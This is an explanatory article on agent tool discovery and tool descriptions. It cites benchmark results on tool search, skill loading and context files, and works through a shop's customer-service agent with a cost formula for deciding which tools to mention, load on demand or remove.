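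The first factor is the hardest to fix, because better search software can't help an agent that doesn't search. In an example from *SING* (2026), an agent had to give the phase of the moon on the day and month that a certain novel's author died, in the year the novel was published. It searched for moon-phase tools and a general encyclopaedia tool, but never for a tool to find out who the author was or when she died. The shop's agent could likewise search for "complaint" tools, find `open_ticket` and stop.

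Grouping tools may make the gaps easier to see. *TaReD* (2026) compared ways of presenting 457 tools in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday chores. An agent completed 52.0% of tasks when it had short descriptions of all the tools, 58.7% when it had a preselected set that it could expand by searching, and 69.3% when the tools were arranged in a hierarchy of capabilities.

Results for skills are mixed. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models at Workday, a business software company. Each model had to find a code hidden in the one relevant skill. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B succeeded 72% of the time when it saw names and descriptions first, and 13% when it saw every skill in full. But with 20 skills, Qwen3-8B succeeded only 38% of the time when it saw names and descriptions first, and 68% when it saw every skill in full. The harness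 prompted the models to pick a skill, so the test measures how well they choose one, not whether they would open one unprompted.

An agent may not need to open a skill if its label contains enough information. In *Skill Blocks* (2026), replacing a full skill with a short stub cut the text GPT-5.5 processed by 27% with about the same accuracy. The agent loaded more of the skill on only 1.4% of questions. Almost all of the saving in that test came from the shorter text rather than from the agent's decisions about what to load.

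### Cutting the default list

Some products have shortened the list of tools that every agent starts with. GitHub cut Copilot's default tools in the VS Code editor from about 40 to 13 and put the rest into four groups that the model can open. This change and a system that predicts which tools a request will need together raised success on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies finished 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

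The prediction system matters because an agent may also fail to open a group. In benchmarks, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time with prediction and 69.0% with the fixed default list. Liu and colleagues selected skills before the agent started work, for a similar purpose.

GitHub chose the 13 core tools partly from usage statistics. That is sensible for tools that agents already recognise as useful, but it would be a mistake for the shop. `issue_refund` had no calls in the audit, so a cut based on usage would remove it, although 60 customers should have had refunds. The shop should rank tools by the number of conversations in which they would have helped.

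Sourcegraph's *Curated default MCP tools* describes a milder cut, in which the code-search company's default address for agents now offers only a smaller set of common tools and a second address offers all of them. An operator can restore a missing tool by switching to the second address, but has to know that it exists.

Even removing a tool and measuring the result can mislead, because a tool may also supply information. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) studied an agent that turns questions into database queries. The researchers removed a tool, then added a read-only substitute that showed the agent the same information. In some tests, removal seemed to make no difference because two large effects cancelled out. In others, the tool seemed essential, although the substitute did better. If the shop removes an `edit_order` tool and the agent's replies get worse, the agent may only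 have needed the delivery date that the tool displayed. In that case, a tool that only shows the date would be a better choice.

An agent with few tools may not need tool search. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* warns that models choose tools much less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50. GitHub's command-line agent skips tool search below about 30 tools, but Anthropic has also suggested using it from about ten, so the developers don't agree on a threshold. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* advises users to turn off tools they don't need, even with tool search running. For the shop's dozen tools, the content of each description probably matters more than when it loads.

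### What a useful mention contains

More text about a project doesn't necessarily help an agent work on it. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three software projects. The agents had either no context file, the full file in the prompt, or reference pages they could open on demand.

| Context | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
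|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study covered 288 runs but only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it could easily have missed a gain of 10 points. In the runs that nearly passed, Khatri found mostly programming mistakes, such as choosing the wrong way to renew a login. General advice about the project's style and structure wouldn't have fixed them.

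One sentence may have changed what an agent did, however. The file for a project called opshin contained a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, which the agent would otherwise have learned only by running them and waiting. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt on average. With the file in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and with the same text available on demand, 1.67 times. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it covers just four tasks, one of which went slightly the other way. The rest of the file could also have contributed.

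A useful mention of a tool should probably give its name, the condition for using it, and the result to expect. A shop might write: "If goods arrive damaged, call `issue_refund`. It pays the customer immediately and returns a confirmation number. `open_ticket` does not pay anyone." A line such as "You can help customers with refunds" leaves the agent to work out which tool pays and when to call it.

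The evidence for including the name, the condition and the result comes from different studies. Agents used uv far more when a context file named it. The instruction that Paturi and colleagues added was largely a condition, telling models to use a tool only when a question specifically required it. Yan and colleagues found that listing tools' inputs and outputs helped their system predict which tools feed into others, while full descriptions added nothing further. However, they studied how to build a menu of tools, not how an agent decides to call one. None of these studies varied the name, the condition and the result separately, so the three-part mention is a reasonable guess that an operator should test.

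An example also helps if the call is complicated. Anthropic reports that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

### A rule for three tools

The shop should mention a tool in its agent's instructions if the agent needs it and can use it safely. It should load a safe tool on demand if the agent rarely needs it, and remove a tool that the agent neither needs nor can use safely. A tool is safe if its own limits keep the damage from a wrong or manipulated call small. Loading a tool on demand doesn't make it safe, because the agent can still find it and call it.

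With invented figures, the rule works like this:

| Tool | Conversations that need it | Worst likely result of a wrong call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund`, capped at the order's price and at $50 | 60 in 1,000 | A $50 loss | Always declare it and mention it |
| `create_customs_form` | 1 in 1,000 | A form that staff have to correct | Load it on demand |
| `export_customer_list` | None | A leak of every customer's address | Remove it and revoke its access |

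How rare is rare enough to defer? Let f be the share of conversations that need the tool, Δ the extra chance that the agent uses it in those conversations if its description is always in the prompt, V the value of each such use, and C the cost per conversation of keeping the description there. C includes both the extra text and any harm to other answers. Keeping the description in the prompt is worthwhile if

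f × Δ × V > C.

Suppose Δ is 0.2, V is $10 and C is half a cent for each of the first two tools. The refund tool's description is then worth 12 cents per conversation, which is more than C, so it should stay. The customs tool's description is worth 0.2 cents, which is less than C, so the agent can search for that tool when needed. To make a search more likely, the system prompt can include a note that tools for customs paperwork exist.

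The shop should declare `alert_safety_team` and mention it in every prompt, even though the tool was needed in only 2 of every 1,000 conversations in the audit. If each report of a dangerous kettle is worth $5,000 to the shop, the same formula values the tool's description at $2 per conversation.

A tool can also be both necessary and unsafe, as `issue_refund` would be without its cap. Describing it better would make an expensive mistake more likely, and removing it would leave customers without refunds. The shop should first apply least privilege, by adding the cap or requiring a person to approve large refunds, and then mention the tool in the agent's instructions.
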